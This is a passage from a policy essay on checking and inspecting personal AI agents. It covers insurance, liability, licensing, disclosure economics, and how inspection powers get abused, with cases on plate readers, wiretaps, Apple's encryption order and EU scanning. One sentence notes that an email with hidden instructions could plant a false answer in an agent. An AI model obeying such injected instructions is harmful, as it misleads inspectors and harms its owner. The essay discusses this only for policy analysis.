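An insurer can rely on the owner's word and investigate only when someone makes a claim, as business insurers already do. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, a manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, but Travelers alleged that it used this only to protect its firewall. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation within two months.

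Insurance for a personal agent could similarly require that the agent has the latest fixes installed and asks the owner before spending money. The insurer would not look at the owner's files in a year without an accident. After an accident, though, the owner would probably have to show the insurer the agent's logs to get paid, and if the agent kept no logs, both sides would have little evidence of what happened.

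Liability rules can pressure owners to accept an inspection without requiring one. In October 2015, the big American card networks moved the cost of counterfeit-card fraud to whichever side, shop or bank, had not adopted chip technology. No law made shops buy chip readers, but a shop without one now paid for fraud that a reader would have stopped. A legislature could similarly presume that an owner who refused a check is at fault when the agent causes harm, unless the owner proves otherwise.

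Otsuka and colleagues found no country with a liability framework for autonomous agents, so these cases fall under older laws. Under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, customers who promptly report unauthorised transfers usually lose little, even if they were careless. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the password to the person who made it and hadn't told the bank to stop that person. It is unclear whether this exception applies to an agent, particularly after the Ninth Circuit called one a tool rather than a person under another law. Banks can't make customers sign away the Act's protection, so shifting more of the loss to owners who refuse a check might require new legislation.

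Liability also works only on owners whom the victim can find and who have something to lose. The anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun would have had little to fear from a stricter liability rule.

A licence would apply before any harm occurs. The state could require one for agents that make payments, publish or contact strangers, but not for those that only read and draft. American radio amateurs already work under a similar arrangement. They pass an exam, and federal rules require them to make their station and its records available to an inspector on request, even if the station is in their home. A licensee who refuses risks a fine or the loss of the licence. Unlicensed agents would be harder to detect than unlicensed radio stations, because a radio signal can be traced to its transmitter, while an agent can look like its owner's browser. Enforcement would therefore depend on banks and websites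 asking to see an agent's licence. In Montana, the licence would also have to satisfy the Right to Compute Act.

### Why silence starts to look bad

Pressure to accept a check can grow even if nobody makes the check compulsory. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that when sellers can easily prove the quality of their goods, buyers have reason to assume the worst about a seller who stays silent. This process is now called unravelling.

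Suppose an insurer covers five agents whose expected claims are $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100 a year. Each owner knows their own agent's figure, but the insurer can learn it only from a check, which is free. The insurer charges the owner of a checked agent that agent's expected claims, and charges every other owner the average expected claims of the unchecked agents.

1. Before any checks, everyone pays $60. The owners of the $20 and $40 agents would pay less after a check, so they take it.
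2. The other three agents average $80. The owner of the $60 agent now saves money by taking the check.
3. The last two average $90, so the owner of the $80 agent takes it as well.
4. The insurer can tell that the one unchecked agent is the worst and charges $100. Its owner gains nothing by staying silent.

The insurer collects $300 at every stage, because the checks only change who pays. The agents become safer only if owners fix faults to get a lower price.

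Unravelling stops earlier if the owner has to spend money or time on a check or give up privacy. At the start of the table, nobody has taken the check.

| Cost of a check to each owner | Agents whose owners take it | Price for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20, $40, $60 and $80 | $100 |
| $15 | $20, $40 and $60 | $90 |
| $25 | $20 and $40 | $80 |
| $45 | None | $60 |

Owners also value privacy differently. Suppose the check is free for everyone except the owner of the safest agent, who would pay $50 to keep its logs closed because they are full of medical letters. The owners of the $40 and $60 agents have them checked, leaving the $20, $80 and $100 agents, whose average risk is about $67. No one else takes the check, since the owner of the $80 agent would pay more after it. The private owner pays about $47 more than the agent's risk justifies, and the owners of the two riskiest agents benefit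 from being grouped with the safest one.

The law professor Scott Peppet applied the theory to personal data in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). Motor insurers had begun to offer discounts to drivers who let a device record their driving. Privacy law mostly tries to give people control over their information, but Peppet argued that this control means little once people can easily share verified facts about themselves. Drivers can still refuse the device, but as careful drivers share their data to get the discount, anyone who refuses eventually looks like a bad driver.

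If Peppet is right, asking for consent more carefully won't solve the problem, and the law has to limit what companies may ask for or how they may use it. Virginia did this for event data recorders in cars, which store details such as speed and braking before a crash. Insurers there may not raise a premium or refuse to renew a policy solely because the owner won't give them access. A similar rule for agents could let services require proof of the software version but forbid them to penalise an owner for refusing access to memory and logs.

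People are less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the theory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second earned more if it was accurate. Players usually revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. Guessers tended to guess too high after silence, unless they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing.

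There is similar evidence from a real market, salad dressing. Alan Mathios found in 2000 that before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory, every low-fat dressing in the study had one and most of the fattier ones didn't. When labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost market share. Evidently, many buyers hadn't assumed that unlabeled dressings were among the fattiest.

The experiment suggests that unravelling would be strongest where someone regularly learns what silent owners were hiding. If the insurer in the example kept charging unchecked agents $60 after the two best had left the group, it would collect $180, pay $240 in claims, and soon notice the loss. A small shop might never learn which of its unchecked visitors were agents. An owner's silence is also ambiguous while many owners have no way to prove anything about their agents, for example when an OpenClaw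 agent runs on a home computer that lacks the hardware to attest to it.

### Pressure, private rules and exclusion

An owner's freedom to refuse a check depends on the consequences of refusing. An owner who can still log in and pay the bill personally loses some convenience, but someone who relies on an agent because poor sight or a tremor makes the bank's website unusable may in practice lose the account. American courts might tolerate that pressure, given Wyman v. James, but consent is not worth much if people must give it to get something essential. A bank could avoid the problem by offering another usable way to bank, such as a staffed phone line.

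Conditional access would also let large companies set rules for agents without any legislature's approval. Constitutional limits on searches don't apply to Amazon, so it could ask for far more than a regulator could. Amazon also has a commercial interest in turning agents away, which makes it hard to tell whether a rule is meant to protect security or to keep out competitors.

Since 2018, the European payment law PSD2 has required banks to admit licensed payment companies that a customer authorises. These companies must hold insurance or a comparable guarantee and identify themselves to the bank with a certificate. A bank may refuse one only for objective reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and must report the refusal to the authorities. A public authority therefore decides who qualifies, and banks can't exclude competitors at will. The same approach could work for companies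 such as Meta, but few private owners could afford to become licensed payment companies to run OpenClaw.

If a service accepted only hardware attestation, the owners most at risk of exclusion might have to rent a shielded machine for roughly $138 a month, based on the Proof-of-Guardrail experiment. Otsuka and colleagues list a two-tiered web among the risks of one set of identity proposals. GrapheneOS users already can't run some banking apps, even though their phones can attest to their software.

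Accepting several forms of proof would help. A service could take a hardware attestation, a report from a free checking program, or a low spending limit enforced by the card company. An owner can alter the free program, so its report is weaker evidence and should give access to fewer services. The card limit needs no inspection. Public money or a levy on large providers could pay for the free checks and for reviewing owners' repairs to open-source code.

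Services could also require a passed check only for risky actions. For the owner who wants OpenClaw to ask before spending more than $50, a shop could let the agent search and compare prices without any proof. It could accept purchases up to $50 with a card limit and have the owner approve larger ones in the bank's app. The agent would need a recent check only to change the delivery address or the account password. An owner who refused the check could make those changes personally and still get most of the benefit of the agent.

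## How inspection powers are abused, and how to limit the risk

Even the owner of a safe agent can have a good reason to refuse a check, because the inspector might use the access for something other than safety. Since no government appears to inspect personal agents yet, the evidence on this risk comes from other systems that let officials see private records. Officials have used such access for purposes beyond the original ones or as a pretext, and thieves have stolen it. Governments have also pressed companies to weaken everyone's protection to keep access possible.

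### Plate readers and immigration enforcement

Flock Safety sells cameras that read the number plates of passing cars and store the results in a database that police forces can share. The company markets them mainly to small towns, for finding stolen cars and missing people. In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported that search logs from the police in Danville, Illinois, contained more than 4,000 searches by state and local officers that were favours or formal help for federal agencies, or that possibly concerned immigration. Officers had to type a reason for each search, and some wrote "immigration" or "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement). ICE had no contract with Flock and got the data by asking local police.

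The logs ran from June 2024 to May 2025, according to Reason's *Illinois Cops Gave ICE Access to More Than 5,000 Surveillance Cameras Nationwide*. In 2023, Illinois had banned the use of its plate data for immigration enforcement. Some of the 4,000 searches may still have been legal, because officers around the country ran them and some of those searches may have had another purpose.

A state audit found that Customs and Border Protection, the federal border agency, had access to Illinois licence plate data through a pilot programme run by the camera company Flock. *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* (Adams, 2025) reports that the audit followed an allegation that police from another state had used the system to look for a woman who had recently had an abortion. Flock denied breaking the law but admitted that it had not set up separate permissions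 for federal users. Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias, the official behind the audit, did not say that the border agency was looking for immigration information, according to an Associated Press report quoted in *Giannoulias audit shows Illinois license plate data shared with US Customs* (Capitol Fax, 2025).

An inspection scheme for agents could come to be used for other purposes in the same way. Suppose a regulator collects lists of agents' skills to find skills that steal passwords. The same lists would show which owners have a skill for filling in asylum forms or tracking a pregnancy, and another agency might ask for them.

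### Licence checks as a pretext

In August 2010, sheriff's deputies, some masked and with guns drawn, entered a barbershop called Strictly Skillz in Orange County, Florida. They handcuffed the barbers and checked their licences. A state inspector had visited two days earlier and found nothing wrong. The deputies had no warrant and relied on the state's power to inspect barbershops. In Berry v. Leslie (2014), a panel of federal appeals judges concluded that the deputies had carried out a criminal raid under the guise of an inspection.

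Police can also use stored records selectively. 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate ‘Immigration Protest’ With AI-Camera System* reported that a California police department had searched plate-reader cameras in connection with a protest. Police should investigate crimes committed at protests, so the search alone doesn't prove that they targeted anyone for their views. But they can easily turn a record of everyone's movements into a list of who attended.

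Officials could easily find a pretext for inspecting an agent. OpenClaw's security advisories are so frequent that an official who wanted to read a journalist's messages could almost always point to an unpatched flaw. Choosing which agents to inspect by a published lottery would help, as would a rule that outdated software never justifies opening the logs.

### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

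Since 1994, American law has required telephone companies to build their networks so that police can intercept calls with a court order. In 2024, investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, had broken into several of these companies. That November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information the companies held because of court-ordered requests from law enforcement. Such information can reveal whom the authorities are watching.

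The intruders also exploited ordinary flaws in network equipment, so they may not have got in through the wiretap systems. The case still shows that foreign spies value access built for the police, and that large companies with experienced security staff can fail to protect it.

A central server with logs from millions of agents would be an even better target, because an agent's files include passwords as well as messages. A scheme that stores no logs can still be at risk if the inspector's program updates itself and has administrator rights on each owner's computer. A thief who stole the key used to sign the updates could take over every computer that runs the program.

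### Britain's order to Apple

Apple's Advanced Data Protection lets people encrypt their iCloud backups, photos and notes with keys that stay on their own devices. Without it, Apple holds the keys and can hand over the contents in response to a legal demand. Early in 2025, the Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read encrypted backups. Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain that February.

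The cryptographer Matthew Green argues in Cryptography Engineering's *Three questions about Apple, encryption, and the U.K* that such an order can endanger people outside Britain. The law doesn't clearly distinguish between British and foreign customers, and other governments would want the same access if Apple built it for one. Because the orders are secret, a company might also have to let its customers believe they still had protection that it had removed.

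The government reportedly withdrew one order and later issued another that was believed to cover only Britain (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026). For almost two years it refused to confirm that any order existed. On 19 November 2026, a tribunal that hears national security cases confirmed that the government had given Apple one (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others*, 2026). The judges did not accept that confirming this would damage national security (Martin, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, 2026). They have not yet considered whether the order is lawful, and a hearing on that is likely in the first half of 2027. New British users still can't switch the feature on, and existing users will eventually have to switch it off.

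Meta could receive a similar order for its promised confidential version of Muse. Unlike a search of one agent, the order would expose every owner it covered, including those no inspector wanted to check.

### Scanning on people's own devices

A company that can't read encrypted files on its servers can still check them on the user's device before they are encrypted. This is called client-side scanning, and it is the closest existing model for a program that checks an agent on its owner's computer.

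In August 2021, Apple announced a system to detect known child abuse images on iPhones. Before a photo went to iCloud, the phone would compute a fingerprint that stayed the same after small changes such as resizing, and compare it with the fingerprints of the known images. Apple would learn nothing until an account had about 30 matches, when its staff would review them. Within weeks, outsiders extracted the fingerprinting program and produced two different pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

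Fourteen security researchers argued in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) that scanning everyone's devices amounts to bulk interception, even if the scanning happens on each device. Whoever controls the list of forbidden images could add political material, and users couldn't detect this because the list has to stay secret. Criminals could study the scanner on their own phones and learn how to evade it, or send someone an innocent-looking picture that triggers it.

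The argument about secret lists is weaker for a program that checks an agent's software, because the owner could read both the program and the list of approved versions. But an update could make the same program search the agent's memory, so the owner's protection depends on what the program can read and who can change it.

The European Commission's 2022 proposal to scan for child sexual abuse material would have covered encrypted messages. By late November 2026, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), negotiators had provisionally excluded them but still disagreed about how far companies could voluntarily scan everything else. At least nine EU governments wanted companies to be able to search for known images, new images and adults grooming children. The European Parliament wanted to limit searches to known images and particular suspects,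 with approval in advance.

A document leaked on 1 December puts the exclusion in doubt. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that Ireland, which leads the talks for the member states, has proposed that the rules on voluntary scanning no longer explicitly protect encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit scanning on people's devices. Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the proposal, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. As of 5 December there is no agreement, and the next talks are due on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary rules will continue until April 2028. Those rules allow voluntary scanning but exempt encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal.

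### Who may question an agent

An agent can answer almost any question about its owner, whereas a scanner for known images can find only those images. On Cryptography Engineering, Green imagines a police force asking people's agents whether their owners have cheated on their taxes or written hate speech in private notes. Officials might call this "privacy preserving", because no officer would read anything and the police would hear only about probable offenders. Running the model at home or in shielded hardware wouldn't prevent such questioning. Green argues that once a capable agent is on someone's phone, what matters is "who is given access to talk to it".

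Until now, cost has limited searches of people's mail, because someone had to read it. An agent that has already read its owner's mail can answer questions about it for a few cents, so a government could afford to question everyone's agent.

Short answers can also reveal a great deal if an inspector is allowed to keep asking questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2 to the power of 20).

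Many of the agents' answers would be wrong. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of a million cheat on their taxes, and that their agents identify 90% of the cheats but wrongly accuse 1% of everyone else. The agents would report 900 cheats and 9,990 honest people, so about 11 of every 12 people reported would be innocent. Someone could also plant a false answer by sending the owner an email with hidden instructions for the agent.

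*With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* (Frazier and Joseph, 2025) explains that an agent's memories are typically its own conclusions about the user. For example, an agent might notice that its owner often goes to a pub after a long day of meetings, and act on that habit. An inspector who opened the memory would see the agent's conclusion, perhaps without the evidence needed to judge it. Frazier and Joseph add that the longer memories last, the more likely someone is to misuse them, demand them in court or steal them.

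### The case for limited monitoring

Despite these dangers, de Mello Barreto argues that carefully limited monitoring can be justified for the most serious threats, such as AI help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. If one company bans a dangerous user, that user can move to another, so companies need a way to warn each other.

A law for AI could follow the model of the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires American banks to keep certain records and report certain transactions. The Supreme Court upheld that Act in 1974, partly because it covered specific kinds of transaction and gave the government no direct access to the records without legal process. The AI law could have automated systems look only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse. De Mello Barreto suggests fixed deletion dates, a ban on using the data for anything else, independent oversight boards and a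 right to sue. Such a law might improve privacy, because companies now decide how far to cooperate with governments and may hand over more than they have to.

In its response to the Apple ruling, the British government argues more broadly that a judge can authorise the police to search a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that there is no reason to treat online data differently. The comparison works well for a search of one suspect's agent, but less well for the order to Apple, which is more like requiring builders to keep a key to every house they build.

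Inspection can also protect privacy. If an agent has a password-stealing skill, its owner is already losing private data to a criminal. Checking the agent's list of skills could stop the theft while revealing much less to the inspector. Even some strong opponents of surveillance want checks. Fight for the Future's *AI Snitches* demands that nobody be able to subpoena an agent's data, but it also calls for independent audits that preserve privacy.

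The case for limited monitoring is persuasive only if the limits last, and they can weaken without anyone voting to change them. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the 1970s, when that sum was worth more than $70,000 in today's money. The threshold stayed the same for decades, so inflation brought many more ordinary transactions under the rule.

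### Safeguards and the abuses they address

| Safeguard | Abuse it mainly limits | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers instead of copies | Theft, new purposes | Officials can add questions later |
| Inspectors separate from police | Pretexts, new purposes | Agencies can do each other informal favours |
| Bar on other uses of findings | New purposes | It needs penalties, and a legislature can repeal it |
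| Notice and a copy to the owner | Selective use, new purposes | The owner may learn of a misuse too late to stop it |
| Public counts | Selective use, new purposes | Totals don't show why each inspection happened |
| Appeal | Compelled weakening, selective use | A ruling can take years |
| Expiry dates | New purposes, compelled weakening | Legislators can renew the power |

**Yes-or-no answers** protect best against theft because the inspector never makes a copy that could be stolen. Google's transfer of location histories to users' phones suggests that such limits work even against a government. To avoid the problem Green describes, the questions should come from a short public list and be about the agent, such as "Does it have this security fix?", and never about the owner's conduct. An ordinary program that the owner can read, rather than the agent's model, should answer them.

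Separating inspectors from police would have made the Florida barbershop raid harder, because the deputies relied on an inspection power. But formal separation can fail. ICE had no direct access to plate-reader data, so it asked officers who did to run searches. An inspectorate for AI agents would need a rule against running searches for others, and its software should not allow searches by an owner's name.

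**A bar on other uses** didn't prevent the searches in Illinois. The law required police in other states to declare in writing that they would not use the data for immigration or abortion cases. It gave the state's auditors a standard to enforce but set no specific penalty for violations. Governments can also lift a bar in an emergency. Congress lifted the confidentiality of census records during the Second World War, and the Census Bureau later gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. Agent inspectors should therefore delete findings quickly as well as promise not to share them.

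**Notice** would have helped even a police department that, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*, didn't know it was sharing data with the border agency. An owner who receives a copy of everything the inspector took can object to anything outside the agreed scope. Like the request for consent, the copy should reach the owner without passing through the agent.

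Public counts and logs that outsiders can examine have the best record of exposing abuse. The Danville logs revealed the immigration searches, and the Illinois audit led Flock to pause its federal pilots. A later audit found another police department sharing plate data with the border agency, and the state ordered an end to that access, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias' Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*.

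These measures blocked some routes but did not end the practice. 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* found that immigration searches continued through a state conservation agency after Flock's reforms. In *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* (November 2026), Wilkins quoted a civil liberties lawyer who had seen "LOL" entered as the reason for a search. A log of agent inspections should require a case number that an auditor can check, since an official can type anything into an open text box. Senator Ron Wyden concluded that the best protection was to take the cameras down, according to 404 Media's *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network*.

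**Appeals** can force a government to explain itself. Apple, Privacy International and others challenged the British order and got official confirmation that it existed. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* dates the group's complaint to March 2025, so this first result took about 20 months. British users have had weaker protection that whole time. An appeal against an order that affects everyone should suspend the order until a court decides, except in an emergency.

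An **expiry date** in the EU made politicians defend a scanning power again, but the power lapsed for less than four months. The earlier permission for voluntary scanning ended in April 2026, after a close fight in the European Parliament in which one vote decided an important amendment, according to an update to Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025). Telecompaper's *EU council seeks to reinstate interim measures against online child sexual abuse* reports that the member states then sought a new law so that companies could "resume" scanning. They had one by late July, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

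### Comparing the two harms

A simple formula can help weigh the harm that unsafe agents do against the harm that inspectors might do. Inspecting an agent is worthwhile if:

**p · d · H > c + a · L**

Here p is the chance that the agent is unsafe, d is the chance that inspection leads to a fix, and H is the harm the fix prevents. The terms weighed against these are c, the cost of the inspection; a, the chance that someone abuses the access; and L, the loss from that abuse.

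Suppose p is 2%, d is 50% and H is $10,000, so the expected benefit is $100. If c is $20, a is 0.1% and L is $50,000, the expected cost is $20 + $50 = $70, and the inspection is worthwhile. If the chance of abuse doubles to 0.2%, the expected cost rises to $120 and the inspection is no longer worthwhile. The expected cost equals the expected benefit when a is 0.16%.

The table applies the formula to different inspections. All the figures are invented, and H is $10,000 throughout.

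| Inspection | p | d | c | a | L | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 2% | 50% | $20 | 0.1% | $50,000 | $100 | $70 |
| The same, with twice the chance of abuse | 2% | 50% | $20 | 0.2% | $50,000 | $100 | $120 |
| Automated version check | 2% | 30% | $1 | 0.01% | $5,000 | $60 | $1.50 |
| Reading the logs of a random agent | 2% | 70% | $200 | 0.2% | $100,000 | $140 | $400 |
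| Reading the logs after a serious complaint | 50% | 70% | $200 | 0.2% | $100,000 | $3,500 | $400 |

The version check finds fewer problems than reading the logs, but it is easily worthwhile because it costs little and exposes almost nothing. Reading the logs makes sense only when there is already good reason to suspect the agent. Both conclusions would hold even with fairly large changes to the figures, but the result of the example with a $100 benefit and a $70 cost would not.

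Nobody has good estimates of the real values. Scans have found many vulnerable agents, but few documented cases show how much such weaknesses harm owners or strangers. The plate-reader searches don't provide a value for *a*, because that would require the total number of searches and a judgement about which of the 4,000 were improper. A regulator could improve the estimates by starting with a small scheme and publishing the faults it fixes and every confirmed misuse.

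Even perfect estimates would leave out three things. One is **rare catastrophes**. Suppose a regulator inspects 10 million agents, with a at 0.1% and L at $50,000. If abuses happen independently, about 10,000 owners lose $500 million in total. If the 0.1% is instead the chance that a thief steals everyone's data at once, the expected loss is still $500 million, but the actual loss is either nothing or $500 billion, which no regulator could compensate. Unsafe agents could also cause a catastrophe, for example if an attack spread from one agent to millions of others. Expected losses don't distinguish a small chance of disaster from many minor losses, so a regulator should separately consider the worst case with inspection and the worst case without it.

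The formula also omits **effects on political freedom**. People may avoid asking an agent about a protest, a union or an illness if they think an official could read the question, even if no official ever does. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found a significant fall in views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance. Other events may have contributed, but the fall suggests that people who have done nothing wrong change what they read when they think they may be watched. This loss affects even owners whom nobody inspects, so a calculation made for each inspection leaves it out.

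Finally, the formula leaves out **who bears each loss**. Many of the benefits go to strangers whom an unsafe agent might have deceived or defamed, while the owner loses privacy. The risk of abuse is also uneven. Suppose the average risk of 0.1% falls entirely on 2% of owners, perhaps immigrants or political activists. Each of them then faces a 5% risk and an expected loss from abuse of $2,500, far more than the $100 benefit. A scheme could therefore pass the test overall and still leave these owners much worse off.
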